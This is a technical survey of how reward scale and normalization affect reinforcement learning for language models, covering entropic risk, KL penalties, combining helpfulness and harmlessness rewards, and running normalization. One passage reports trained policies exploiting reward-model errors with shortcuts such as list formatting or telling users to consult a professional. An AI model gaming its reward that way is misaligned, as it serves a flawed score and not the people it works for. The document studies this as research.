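Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives E[exp(lambda d)] = 1, where d is the prediction minus the target. The solution is a prediction of -(1/lambda) ln E[exp(-lambda × target)], which is the entropic risk measure of the target. Because the loss depends only on d, adding the same constant to the prediction and the target no longer changes it. Reward scale still matters, because d grows with the rewards and remains in the exponent. The loss outperformed two existing losses on trading problems, some with known exact solutions, and on a harder combinatorial task.

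Better arithmetic cannot remove the whole difficulty, because rare outcomes dominate an average of exponentials and a learner has to see them to estimate that average. Bahrami and colleagues studied the recursive formulation with rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that the learner can query at will. The number of samples their method needs grows with exp(|lambda|/(1 - gamma)). With gamma at 0.9 and lambda at 1, this factor is about 22,000. Doubling the reward scale has the same effect as doubling lambda, and raises the factor to about 485 million. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) also prove, in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, that no method learning from a fixed dataset can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

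### Risk-seeking training of language models

To counter the loss of variety that often follows reinforcement learning, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use an entropic objective in which lambda is negative. The only change to the training code is the advantage of each response, which becomes

-(1/lambda) × [exp(-lambda R) / (average of exp(-lambda R)) - 1],

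where the average covers all the responses sampled for the same prompt.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem and only one is correct, with a reward of 1. That answer's advantage is 0.94 in risk-neutral training and 2.14 when lambda is -2. If 15 of the 16 are correct, setting lambda to -2 lowers each correct answer's advantage from 0.06 to 0.03. Training therefore puts more weight on hard problems. The total size of the advantages is largest for problems with a success rate of 1/(1 + exp(-lambda/2)), which is 50% in risk-neutral training, 27% when lambda is -2 and 2% when it is -8.

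These figures hold only if a correct answer earns one point more than an incorrect one. Some training code gives 1 for a correct answer and -1 for an incorrect one. Adding a constant to both rewards does not move the peak, but here the difference between them is also 2 instead of 1, so a lambda of -2 acts like -4 and the peak moves from 27% to 12%.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with 100 possible actions. The best action earned 1, but the policy started concentrated around a different peak with a reward of 0.6. Risk-neutral training stayed at 0.6, while risk-seeking training reached the best action when lambda was -4 or lower. Each action has a fixed reward, so always choosing the best one is optimal at every lambda, and the risk-seeking objective changes only the course of training. Jiang and colleagues also prove that a strong enough risk preference makes every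 update raise the probability of the best action, but beyond some point a stronger preference makes the increases smaller.

They then trained five language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The table gives average success rates (in percent) on six competition-style benchmarks for some of these runs, with one attempt (pass@1) and with up to 32 (pass@32).

| Model and training data | GRPO, pass@1 | Risk-seeking, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | Risk-seeking, pass@32 |
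|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The gains with many attempts are consistent, though five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. With the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, two methods designed for pass@k scored higher than the risk-seeking method on pass@32, at 51.0 and 49.8, but lower on pass@1. For two of the five models, the risk-seeking version still solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had very many attempts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the best policy may have been too far from the starting point. They recommend a lambda of -2 as a compromise, because stronger settings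 solved more of the training problems at least once but raised the average reward more slowly.

A logarithm can also give hard problems more weight. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MaxRL, a method that maximizes the average of ln p over prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt. Each prompt's gradient is weighted by 1/p, so a problem with a 1% success rate counts 50 times as much as one with a 50% success rate. If a correct answer received 10 points instead of 1, the logarithm of the average reward would rise by ln 10 on every prompt and the relative weights would stay the same. But if every answer received an extra 0.1, the weights would become 1/(p + 0.1), and the ratio would fall from 50 to about 5.5.

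MaxRL takes its logarithm from maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method with well-understood guarantees. Sun and colleagues argue that these guarantees do not apply to MaxRL, because the policy generates its own training data. In their framework, the right weighting of prompts depends on the utility the developer chooses.

### The soft maximum behind a KL penalty

The entropic risk measure also appears in ordinary KL-penalized training. The best policy there is the exponential tilt of the reference model, and its score is beta × ln Z. Since Z is the average of exp(R/beta) over the reference model's responses, this score is

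beta × ln E_ref[exp(R/beta)].

The best achievable score is the entropic risk measure of the reward under the reference model, with lambda = -1/beta. It equals the guaranteed reward that a risk-seeking agent would value as much as the uncertain reward of one random response from the reference model.

In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.5 and the highest is 2. With beta at 1, the formula gives 0.77. If we multiply the rewards by ten and convert the result back to the original units, we get 1.77. If we divide them by ten instead, we get 0.52. A larger reward scale moves the value from the reference model's average toward the maximum, so researchers often call the formula a soft maximum.

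The penalized objective is risk-seeking only over the choice of response, which the policy controls. If a coin toss in the environment decides between 0 and 3, the objective values it at 1.5, the ordinary average. Eysenbach and Levine warn about an objective that ignores this distinction, showing that maximizing ln E[exp(return)], with the environment's randomness inside the average, rewards variance. That objective would value the coin toss at 2.36, as if the agent could partly choose how the coin landed.

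### An adversary who alters the reward

A regularized policy is also the best response to an imaginary adversary who changes the rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes the adversary can make. In the notation used here, the adversary subtracts an amount D(y) from the reward of each response y, subject to

E_ref[exp(D/beta)] ≤ 1.

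For any policy, the lowest average reward the adversary can cause equals the average original reward minus beta × KL(pi || pi_ref). Maximizing the penalized objective therefore maximizes the worst-case average reward.

To see why, compare pi with the tilted distribution that is proportional to pi_ref × exp(D/beta). The KL divergence between them cannot be negative, and rearranging that fact gives

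E_pi[D] ≤ beta × KL(pi || pi_ref) + beta × ln E_ref[exp(D/beta)].

The constraint makes the last term zero or negative, so the adversary can lower the average reward by at most beta × KL(pi || pi_ref). It reaches this limit with D = beta × ln(pi/pi_ref), which lowers the reward of responses that the policy gives more often than the reference model does and raises the reward of the others.

In the running example with beta at 1, the adversary responds to the best policy by changing the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.77 each. Since the three rewards are now equal, the policy gains nothing by changing its probabilities. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves for a wide class of penalties that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This is a weak guarantee when all responses have the same altered reward, because every other policy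 is then optimal too.

The adversary's constraint does not include the original reward R, so multiplying the rewards by ten does not change which alterations are permitted. With beta at 1, the adversary can take at most ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 points, from the third response. That could cancel a reward of 2 but is only about 12% of a reward of 20. To make the permitted alterations grow with the reward, a developer has to multiply beta by the same factor.

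Entropy bonuses have a similar interpretation, which Eysenbach and Levine illustrate with two actions that earn rewards of 2 and 1. With a temperature of 1, the adversary changes both rewards to 2.31. Brekelmans and colleagues object that this adversary only raises rewards, so the result doesn't imply protection against an action turning out worse than expected. They replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, which changes the objective only by a constant. The adversary then changes both rewards to 1.62, lowering the first by 0.38 and raising the second by 0.62.

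Even in the KL version, the adversary must balance reductions with increases, because the average of D under the reference model cannot be positive. The permitted set therefore excludes the error of a reward model that overrates one response and scores the rest correctly. A weaker guarantee still holds. If D is the amount by which the reward model overrates each response, the policy's true average reward is at least its penalized score minus beta × ln E_ref[exp(D/beta)].

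In the earlier case, where the reward model overrates a worthless third response by 2 points, the guarantee at the original scale is 0.77 - 0.49, or about 0.27. The true average is 0.38. Doubling the scores also doubles the error, and the guarantee falls to 0.13 in the original units. At ten times the scale, it is close to zero. Multiplying beta by the same factor as the scores would keep it at 0.27.

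## Adding reward models: each one's scale acts as a weight

Developers often want a language model to be both helpful and harmless, and train a separate reward model for each quality. The usual way to train one policy on both is to add the scores, each with its own weight:

R(y) = w1 × R1(y) + w2 × R2(y).

Multiplying the second model's scores by c turns its term into w2 × c × R2(y), which is the same as multiplying the weight w2 by c. This can change the best policy even when the objective has no KL penalty, entropy bonus or risk sensitivity, because each reward has its own units.

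Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and response B scores 1 and 0.9. With both weights at 1, A has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 5 still leaves B ranked above A for harmlessness, but the totals become 3.0 for A and 5.5 for B, so B now has the higher total.

The weights and scales together determine how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth. Choosing B over A gives up 1 point of helpfulness to gain 0.7 points of harmlessness, so B gets the higher combined reward when a point of harmlessness is worth more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, points of helpfulness.

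Multiplying the whole sum by 5 gives totals of 11 and 9.5, so A still wins. Under a KL penalty, this has the same effect as dividing beta by 5. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model produces A and B equally often. With the original scores, the best policy produces A 1.35 times as often as B, and multiplying the whole sum by 5 raises this ratio to about 4.5. If only the harmlessness scores are multiplied by 5, the best policy produces B about 12 times as often as A. Changing beta can't make the policy prefer A again, because beta only controls how strongly the policy favors the higher total, and B now has the higher total.

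Robot designers face the same problem with physical units. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2020) describes a vacuuming robot whose reward might combine the floor area it cleans, its energy use in kilowatt-hours and the effort of its motors in newtons. Recording energy use in watt-hours instead would multiply that penalty by 1,000.

### Shifts, and rules other than addition

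If the agent cannot change the length of the episode, adding a constant to one of the rewards changes every response's total by the same amount, so the differences between totals stay the same. Under other ways of combining scores, adding a constant can change which response is preferred. The table shows which response each rule selects. The threshold rule selects the most helpful response with a harmlessness score of at least 0.5.

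| Rule | Original scores | Harmlessness × 10 | Harmlessness + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | B | A |
| Product | B | B | A |
| Minimum of the two scores | B | A | A |
| Threshold | B | A | A |

Unlike ranking by the sum, ranking by the product depends on each reward's shift but not its scale. Multiplying one reward by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so their order stays the same, but adding 2 to harmlessness changes the products to 4.4 for A and 2.9 for B. Ranking by the minimum depends on both scale and shift. The threshold rule also depends on the scale and shift of the harmlessness scores, unless the developer adjusts the threshold to match, but the scale of the helpfulness scores doesn't matter.

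Training a reward model on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in its scores. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best when rewards are summed, but it can when they are multiplied, thresholded or combined by taking the minimum. Those methods therefore need scores with a meaningful zero point.

Applying a curve to each reward before adding them also requires choosing a scale for each reward. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve borrowed from economists' utility functions, which is steep where a reward is low and flat where it is high. Models trained this way scored as more helpful and less harmful than models trained on a weighted average of the rewards.

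### Harsanyi's theorem

Choosing a common unit for several rewards is a version of the old economic problem of comparing utilities between people. Because choices between lotteries don't determine the scale of a utility function, Alice's choices may show how strongly she prefers coffee to tea relative to her other preferences, but they can't show whether that preference is stronger than Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

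Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a well-known argument for adding utilities. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it assumes that each person in a fixed group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the overall ranking also obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and that if someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall. Under these conditions, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with every weight positive.

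The result also applies to reward models. A policy is a lottery over responses, and each reward model ranks policies by expected reward. If the overall ranking meets the same conditions, it must order policies by a weighted sum of their expected rewards.

The unanimity condition rules out products and minimums. Suppose one policy gives a response scoring 4 and 0 half the time and a response scoring 0 and 4 the other half, while another policy always gives a response scoring 1 and 1. The first policy has the higher average on both rewards (2 against 1), but its average product and average minimum are both 0, and the second policy's are both 1.

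A developer who wants every response to be both helpful and harmless might well prefer the second policy, and would then have to reject the unanimity condition. Greaves notes a similar objection from people who value equality for its own sake.

Even if we accept its conditions, Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the positive multipliers. The unanimity condition doesn't apply to A and B, because A is more helpful and B is more harmless. The harmlessness scores still satisfy every condition of the theorem after being multiplied by 5. Greaves accepts this criticism and agrees that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, because each person's utility function comes from a separate ranking and shares no unit with anyone else's.

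Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. Someone's well-being could be a curved function of that utility and still rank every certain outcome as the utility does. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one. The worry is more practical for reward models, because a response that gains two points need not be twice as much of an improvement as one that gains one.

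### Range and variance normalization

One way to set the multipliers is to give every reward the same spread. Range normalization does this by dividing each reward by the difference between its highest and lowest scores, while variance normalization divides each reward by its standard deviation.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare these methods in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh each theory's verdicts by the theory's probability, but they intend their arguments to apply to people's utilities too. They judge the methods by "equal say", the idea that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions.

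Range normalization is simple, and it treats a reward with a few very low scores the same as its mirror image with a few very high ones. Two other proposals, equalizing the distance from the mean to the maximum or from the minimum to the mean, treat them differently. But the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a harmlessness model scores 50 responses at 0 and another 50 at 1. A helpfulness model scores one of these 100 responses at -10, one at 10, 49 at -1 and 49 at 1.

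| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Helpfulness points worth one harmlessness point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.73 | 3.5 |

Two unusual responses make the helpfulness range ten times as wide as it would be without them, so range normalization gives ordinary differences in helpfulness very little weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a moral example of the same effect. Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her other 1% goes to a theory that classes almost every act as either permitted or forbidden, and forbids lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Under this normalization, Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, despite being almost certain of utilitarianism.

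They also offer two formal arguments for variance normalization. A reward that gives every response the same score doesn't influence any choice. If we plot a reward's scores for n responses as a point in n-dimensional space, its straight-line distance from the nearest constant reward is proportional to its standard deviation, so rewards at equal distance have equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate, the argument leads to range normalization.

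The other argument is that theories should have equal voting power. A small increase in any theory's probability should raise the expected value of the decision, measured by that theory, by the same amount. Only variance normalization achieves this consistently. But if we count only how often the increase changes the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument favors equalizing each theory's average difference in value between two random options.

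Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalization is best. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another researcher who worked on the project with them, calls the search for a normalization a failure in a certain sense, because none was clearly best. It adds that no normalization is independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one utility function dictate the outcome or picks options that are worse according to every utility function.

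When we add a response C to the original pair and use range normalization, C's scores can determine whether A or B has the highest total. If C scores 0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, B has the highest normalized total. If C instead scores 1 for helpfulness and -3 for harmlessness, the harmlessness range becomes 3.9 and A has the highest total.

A more basic objection to normalization is that some rewards should count for more than others. A decision may be unimportant according to a theory, and a reward model for formatting may measure something much less important than safety. Normalization gives every reward the same spread, regardless of its importance. The developer can add weights afterward, but has to choose them on some other basis.

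Normalizing separately for each decision can also produce cycles. With only two options, every reward that distinguishes them ends up with a gap of the same size between them, so adding the rewards amounts to a majority vote. Suppose one reward ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Normalizing once over all the decisions an agent might face avoids this and allows some decisions to matter more than others, but it requires knowing how each reward's scores are distributed across all those decisions.

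### Do log-odds supply a common unit?

A one-point lead means the same win rate in every well-fitted Bradley–Terry model, whether the model scores helpfulness or harmlessness, so these rewards might seem to need no normalization.

Economists have made a similar proposal for people. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth suggested counting everyone's smallest perceptible increase in pleasure as equal. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) develops this idea using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects with a fixed probability, typically 75%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or 1.10 points.

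Their main condition is that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person cannot tell the difference. A change that is just noticeable to any one person must then also be just noticeable to society. They prove that social welfare is therefore a weighted sum in which each person's utility is divided by that person's just-noticeable difference. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, derives an equally weighted sum from a different condition, that if half the population notices and likes a change and the other half cannot notice any loss, the change is an improvement.

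For reward models, the weakness of this unit is that it measures how reliably people tell responses apart, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters agree that one answer is better formatted than another, and 80% agree that the second answer is safer. The fitted differences are 4.60 and 1.39 points, so an unweighted sum prefers the better-formatted answer. Rater noise also changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. In the earlier example, the careful raters' fitted difference was 2.6 times the hurried raters', so hiring careful raters only for harmlessness would make the same difference in harmlessness count 2.6 times as much against helpfulness.

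Log-odds are harder to interpret when raters want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* points out that pooled comparisons then give a score whose odds partly reflect how the developer sampled the comparisons and fitted the model. Reward models can share log-odds as a statistical unit, but treating that unit as equally valuable in each model is a further choice.

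### The log-sigmoid-centered transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what the trained policy should do. They want it to produce the responses the reference model would produce, given that those responses are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y under such a policy is proportional to

pi_ref(y) × P(good given y).

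To control the strength of training, they raise the second factor to the power 1/beta. The best policy under a KL penalty is already known to be proportional to pi_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/beta), where u is the reward used in training. The two formulas agree if

u(y) = ln P(good given y).

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen benchmark response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is sigma(R(y) - R_bench), where R_bench is the benchmark's score, so

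u(y) = ln sigma(R(y) - R_bench).

This is the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation. Subtracting the benchmark's score removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid is nearly linear for scores far below the benchmark and flattens toward zero above it.

The flattening greatly reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.31, so at a beta of 1 the best policy multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies that ratio by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

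To combine several qualities, Wang and colleagues assume that for a given prompt and response, the judgment on each quality is independent of the others. The probability that the response is good on every quality is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(y) = sum over i of ln sigma(R_i(y) - R_i,bench).

Adding the transformed rewards therefore trains the policy to give responses that are good on every quality, whereas adding the raw rewards lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on another.

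Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the benchmark 90% of the time on both qualities with one that does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The balanced response has odds of 9 to 1 on each quality, and the uneven response has odds of about 0.82 and 99, so both pairs multiply to 81. The raw log-odds therefore have equal sums, and training on them at a beta of 1 leaves the relative odds of the two responses unchanged. The transformed rewards correspond to probabilities of 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.4455 for the uneven one, so training on them multiplies the balanced response's relative odds by about 1.8.

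The transformation also limits the damage from a wrong scale. Suppose the second reward model's scores, measured from the benchmark, are twice as large as they should be. With raw rewards, training now multiplies the uneven response's relative odds by 11. With transformed rewards, training still favors the balanced response, by a factor of 1.98, up from 1.82. This protection applies above the benchmark, where the curve is flat. Far below the benchmark, the transformed reward is almost linear, so scale again acts as a weight.

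Setting benchmarks is another way of choosing an exchange rate between the rewards. In the original example, setting both benchmarks at 0 gives A a 48% chance of being good on both qualities and B a 52% chance, so B wins. Lowering the harmlessness benchmark to -2 makes nearly every response count as harmless, and A wins by 79% to 69%. Wang and colleagues use benchmarks this way and note that lowering the benchmark for one reward shifts training toward the others.

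They trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each on public comparisons of dialogue responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with a range of KL penalties. For the combined goal, they counted a response as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared their method with a weighted sum of the raw scores, trying nine weightings and reporting the best.

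The transformed sum had a higher success rate. Wang and colleagues found the same when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 samples by combined score, which shows that the gain doesn't depend on the training algorithm. The transformed sum also did better at low KL divergence, where the policy has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, so they attribute that part of the gain to the emphasis on being good at both qualities. The advantage was much larger at high divergence, where the policy trained on raw scores got worse. In separate tests on a single quality, policies trained on raw scores used more shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

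The success measure somewhat favors the transformed sum because it counts success on both rewards, which is what the method aims for. The larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. A test of the transformation's two parts separately, on helpfulness alone, supports the derivation. Centering the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected for a shift, and applying the log-sigmoid without centering made results worse.

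The independence assumption can fail when people disagree about a response for a reason that affects both qualities. Some raters may find detailed medical advice both helpful and harmful, while others find it neither. In the example where both win rates are 0.9, this hardly matters, because the chance of being good on both must lie between 0.8 and 0.9 whatever the correlation. When both win rates are 0.5, that chance could be anything from 0 to 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25.

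### Constraints with thresholds

A developer can avoid a common unit by maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for the other:

maximize the average of R1 subject to average R2 ≥ T.

The scale of R1 then has no effect. If R2 becomes c × R2 + b, replacing T with cT + b leaves the permitted policies unchanged.

Suppose average harmlessness must be at least 0.5 and only A and B are available. The best policy gives A 57% of the time and B 43% of the time, and has an average helpfulness of 1.57. This policy is also optimal for a weighted sum in which a point of harmlessness is worth 1.43 points of helpfulness, the rate at which A and B tie. The constraint determines this exchange rate. If we multiply both the harmlessness scores and the threshold by 5, the rate falls to 0.29 and the policy stays the same.

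A limit on the average still allows individual bad responses. Here the policy gives A more than half the time, even though A scores only 0.2 for harmlessness. Requiring every response to score at least 0.5 would leave only B.

The developer also has to choose T. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. For language models, Wang and colleagues mention earlier work by Moskovitz and others that finds thresholds for individual reward models but requires access to the true quality of responses.

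### A separate KL budget for each objective

Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose limiting how far each objective can move the policy. Their method, MO-MPO, extends Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), with its KL budget for each update, to several objectives. For each objective k, it finds the distribution q_k that earns the most from that objective alone, subject to

KL(q_k || pi_old) ≤ epsilon_k,

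where pi_old is the current policy. As in MPO, the solution is an exponential tilt whose coefficient, here eta_k, grows in proportion to the rewards, so rescaling one objective leaves its q_k unchanged. The method then fits a single new policy to all these distributions, with a cap on the total change. The developer expresses priorities through the budgets, with a larger epsilon_k giving that objective more influence.

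They tested this on a choice between three actions with two objectives. When the rewards were comparable in scale, MO-MPO and a weighted sum made the same choices: a compromise action when the objectives had equal priority, and the favored objective's best action otherwise. Multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20 did not change MO-MPO's choices, but the weighted sum then always chose that objective's best action, even with a weight of 0.1 on it and 0.9 on the other.

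Results were similar for a simulated humanoid that had to run fast while keeping its movements economical. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained many policies with different weights or budgets. They measured the range of good trade-offs each method found by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of its policies improves on. MO-MPO's hypervolume was 18% larger than the weighted method's with the original movement penalty and about 2.7 times as large after they multiplied the penalty by 10. Dividing the penalty's weight by 10 would in principle undo the rescaling, so the result mainly shows that weights suited to one scale can fail at another.

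However, the two methods tied on a robot-hand task where the objectives had similar scales and did not conflict. On a task of imitating recorded human movement, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume, though partly because some of its policies put too much or too little emphasis on one of the five objectives.

For small budgets, the method is close to variance normalization. The weak-tilt formula gives a divergence of about Var(R_k)/(2 eta_k²), and setting this equal to epsilon_k gives

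eta_k ≈ (standard deviation of R_k) / sqrt(2 epsilon_k).

The tilt depends on R_k/eta_k, so each update favors actions roughly according to a weighted sum of the rewards. Each reward is divided by its standard deviation and weighted by sqrt(epsilon_k). In the three-action test, budgets of 0.01 and 0.002 acted like weights in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Methods such as GDPO apply a similar idea to language models by standardizing each reward across a group of sampled responses before adding the rewards together.

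Budgets therefore share the main weakness of variance normalization, which is that an objective with only trivial differences can have as much influence as one with serious differences. The exchange rate can also change during training, because the standard deviation comes from the current policy. If training makes nearly every response harmless, the harmlessness scores bunch together and eta_k shrinks. Each remaining point of difference then counts for more, even if it is only an error in the reward model.

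## Normalizing a single reward with fixed or running statistics

Training code often normalizes a reward so that one set of hyperparameters works for many tasks or reward models. Dividing the reward by s before subtracting a KL penalty with coefficient beta gives the same best policy as leaving the reward unscaled and multiplying beta by s. Likewise, an entropy bonus with temperature alpha has an effective temperature of alpha × s. Dividing by a constant s only changes the units of beta, but if s changes during training, the objective changes too.

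The table compares the common procedures, with m for a mean and s for a standard deviation. It assumes the code adds the penalty after normalizing the reward.

| Procedure | New reward | Affine? | Effective coefficient in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed mean | R - m | Yes | beta |
| Divide by a standard deviation measured once | (R - m)/s | Yes | beta × s |
| Divide by a running standard deviation | R/s | Yes, at any one moment | beta × s, which drifts |
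| Whiten each batch | (R - m)/s, with both from the current batch | Yes, within a batch | beta × s, which varies between batches |
| Clip | R, capped at -1 and 1 | No | beta inside the range; differences beyond it vanish |
| Squash with a logarithm | ln(1 + R) for positive R | No | about beta × (1 + R) for small differences near R |

### Measuring the statistics once

Ziegler and colleagues normalized each reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces their code and explains the procedure (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The program scores a sample of responses, computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores, and stores a gain of 1/s and a bias of -m/s. The reward is the gain times the raw score, plus the bias. For example, if the raw scores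 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is -1.5.

These responses always come from the fixed reference model, so s changes only when the reward model does, not as the policy trains. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times as new human comparisons arrived, randomly reinitializing its final layer each time. Normalizing each version kept differences in scale between versions from changing the strength of the penalty.

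Even so, the same beta can have different effects with two normalized reward models, because s combines score differences between responses to the same prompt with differences in average score between prompts. Only the differences between responses to the same prompt affect the best policy.

Suppose each prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. At a beta of 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code, the best policy is 22 nats from the reference model. Without normalization, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change that policy. With normalization, constants that give the prompts' means a standard deviation of 3 raise s, the standard deviation across all scores, from 1 to 3.16. Normalizing then divides the differences within each prompt by 3.16, and if beta is fixed, the distance falls to 2.2 nats. A controller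 that adjusts beta to reach a KL target would correct for this.

Some training pipelines subtract a mean from the reward without rescaling it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifts the reward so that labelers' demonstrations score 0 on average. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) does the same with human-written summaries in its reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts.

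Their reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 on validation data. They used a beta of 0.05 for all three. If the spread within each prompt differed in the same proportions, then by the weak-tilt formula the largest model's best policy would be about twice as far from its reference model, in nats, as the middle one's.

The clearest failures were two runs of the smallest model, which reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. A GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Reward scale does not explain these failures, though, because the smallest model's rewards had neither the widest nor the narrowest spread.

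### When the divisor follows the policy

The spread of rewards often narrows during training because the policy stops giving poor responses. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the running standard deviation falls from 2 to 1. The effective coefficient then falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their raw scores differ by half a point, the best policy gives the better one about 12 times as often as the other before the spread narrows and 148 times as often afterward, even though beta and the raw scores haven't changed.

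This process can reinforce itself, because a weaker penalty lets the policy become more concentrated, which narrows the spread of rewards and weakens the penalty again. In the running example, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.671 under the reference model. The table shows what happens at a beta of 0.5 if the policy reaches its optimum before each update of the divisor.

| Update | Divisor s | Effective coefficient | Third response's probability |
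|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.671 | 0.335 | 0.856 |
| Second | 0.398 | 0.199 | 0.980 |
| Third | 0.142 | 0.071 | over 0.999 |

With a fixed divisor, the probability would stay at 0.856. With a running one, the penalty soon has almost no effect.

At a beta of 1, by contrast, the process settles with the third response at a probability of about 0.45. The boundary between the two outcomes is a beta of about 0.79. Averaging the standard deviation over more batches slows the process, but it can still run away. A lower limit on the divisor would prevent that.

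The spread can also grow, for example when a game-playing agent finds a new source of points. The divisor then rises, and the penalty becomes stronger in the original units.

### Normalizing the reward alone or with the penalty

If the code subtracts the penalty before dividing by s, the division scales the whole objective, so the effective coefficient remains beta however much s changes.

In practice, some methods normalize the reward before adding the KL penalty, and others normalize afterward. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives a formula that standardizes the reward alone, using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's 2019 code normalizes the reward and penalty together. It calculates a KL penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) and adds the reward model's score at the last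 token. It then rescales these per-token rewards to a standard deviation of 1. This step, called whitening, usually also sets the mean to 0, but this code restores the original mean.

Restoring the mean has a side effect. A token's reward r becomes

r/s + m × (1 - 1/s),

and the second term is the same for every token, so its total depends on the length of the response. This made no difference in OpenAI's tasks on writing style, where every response had 24 tokens, but it can matter for summaries. Suppose a typical summary has 30 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalties are negligible. Then m is 0.1, s is about 0.54 and the constant is about -0.086 per token. Ten extra tokens cost as much as 0.46 points of the original score.

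Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which the GPT judge preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference to the judge's preference. The per-token constant might explain the shortening, provided the code does not also add it to the padding after each summary.

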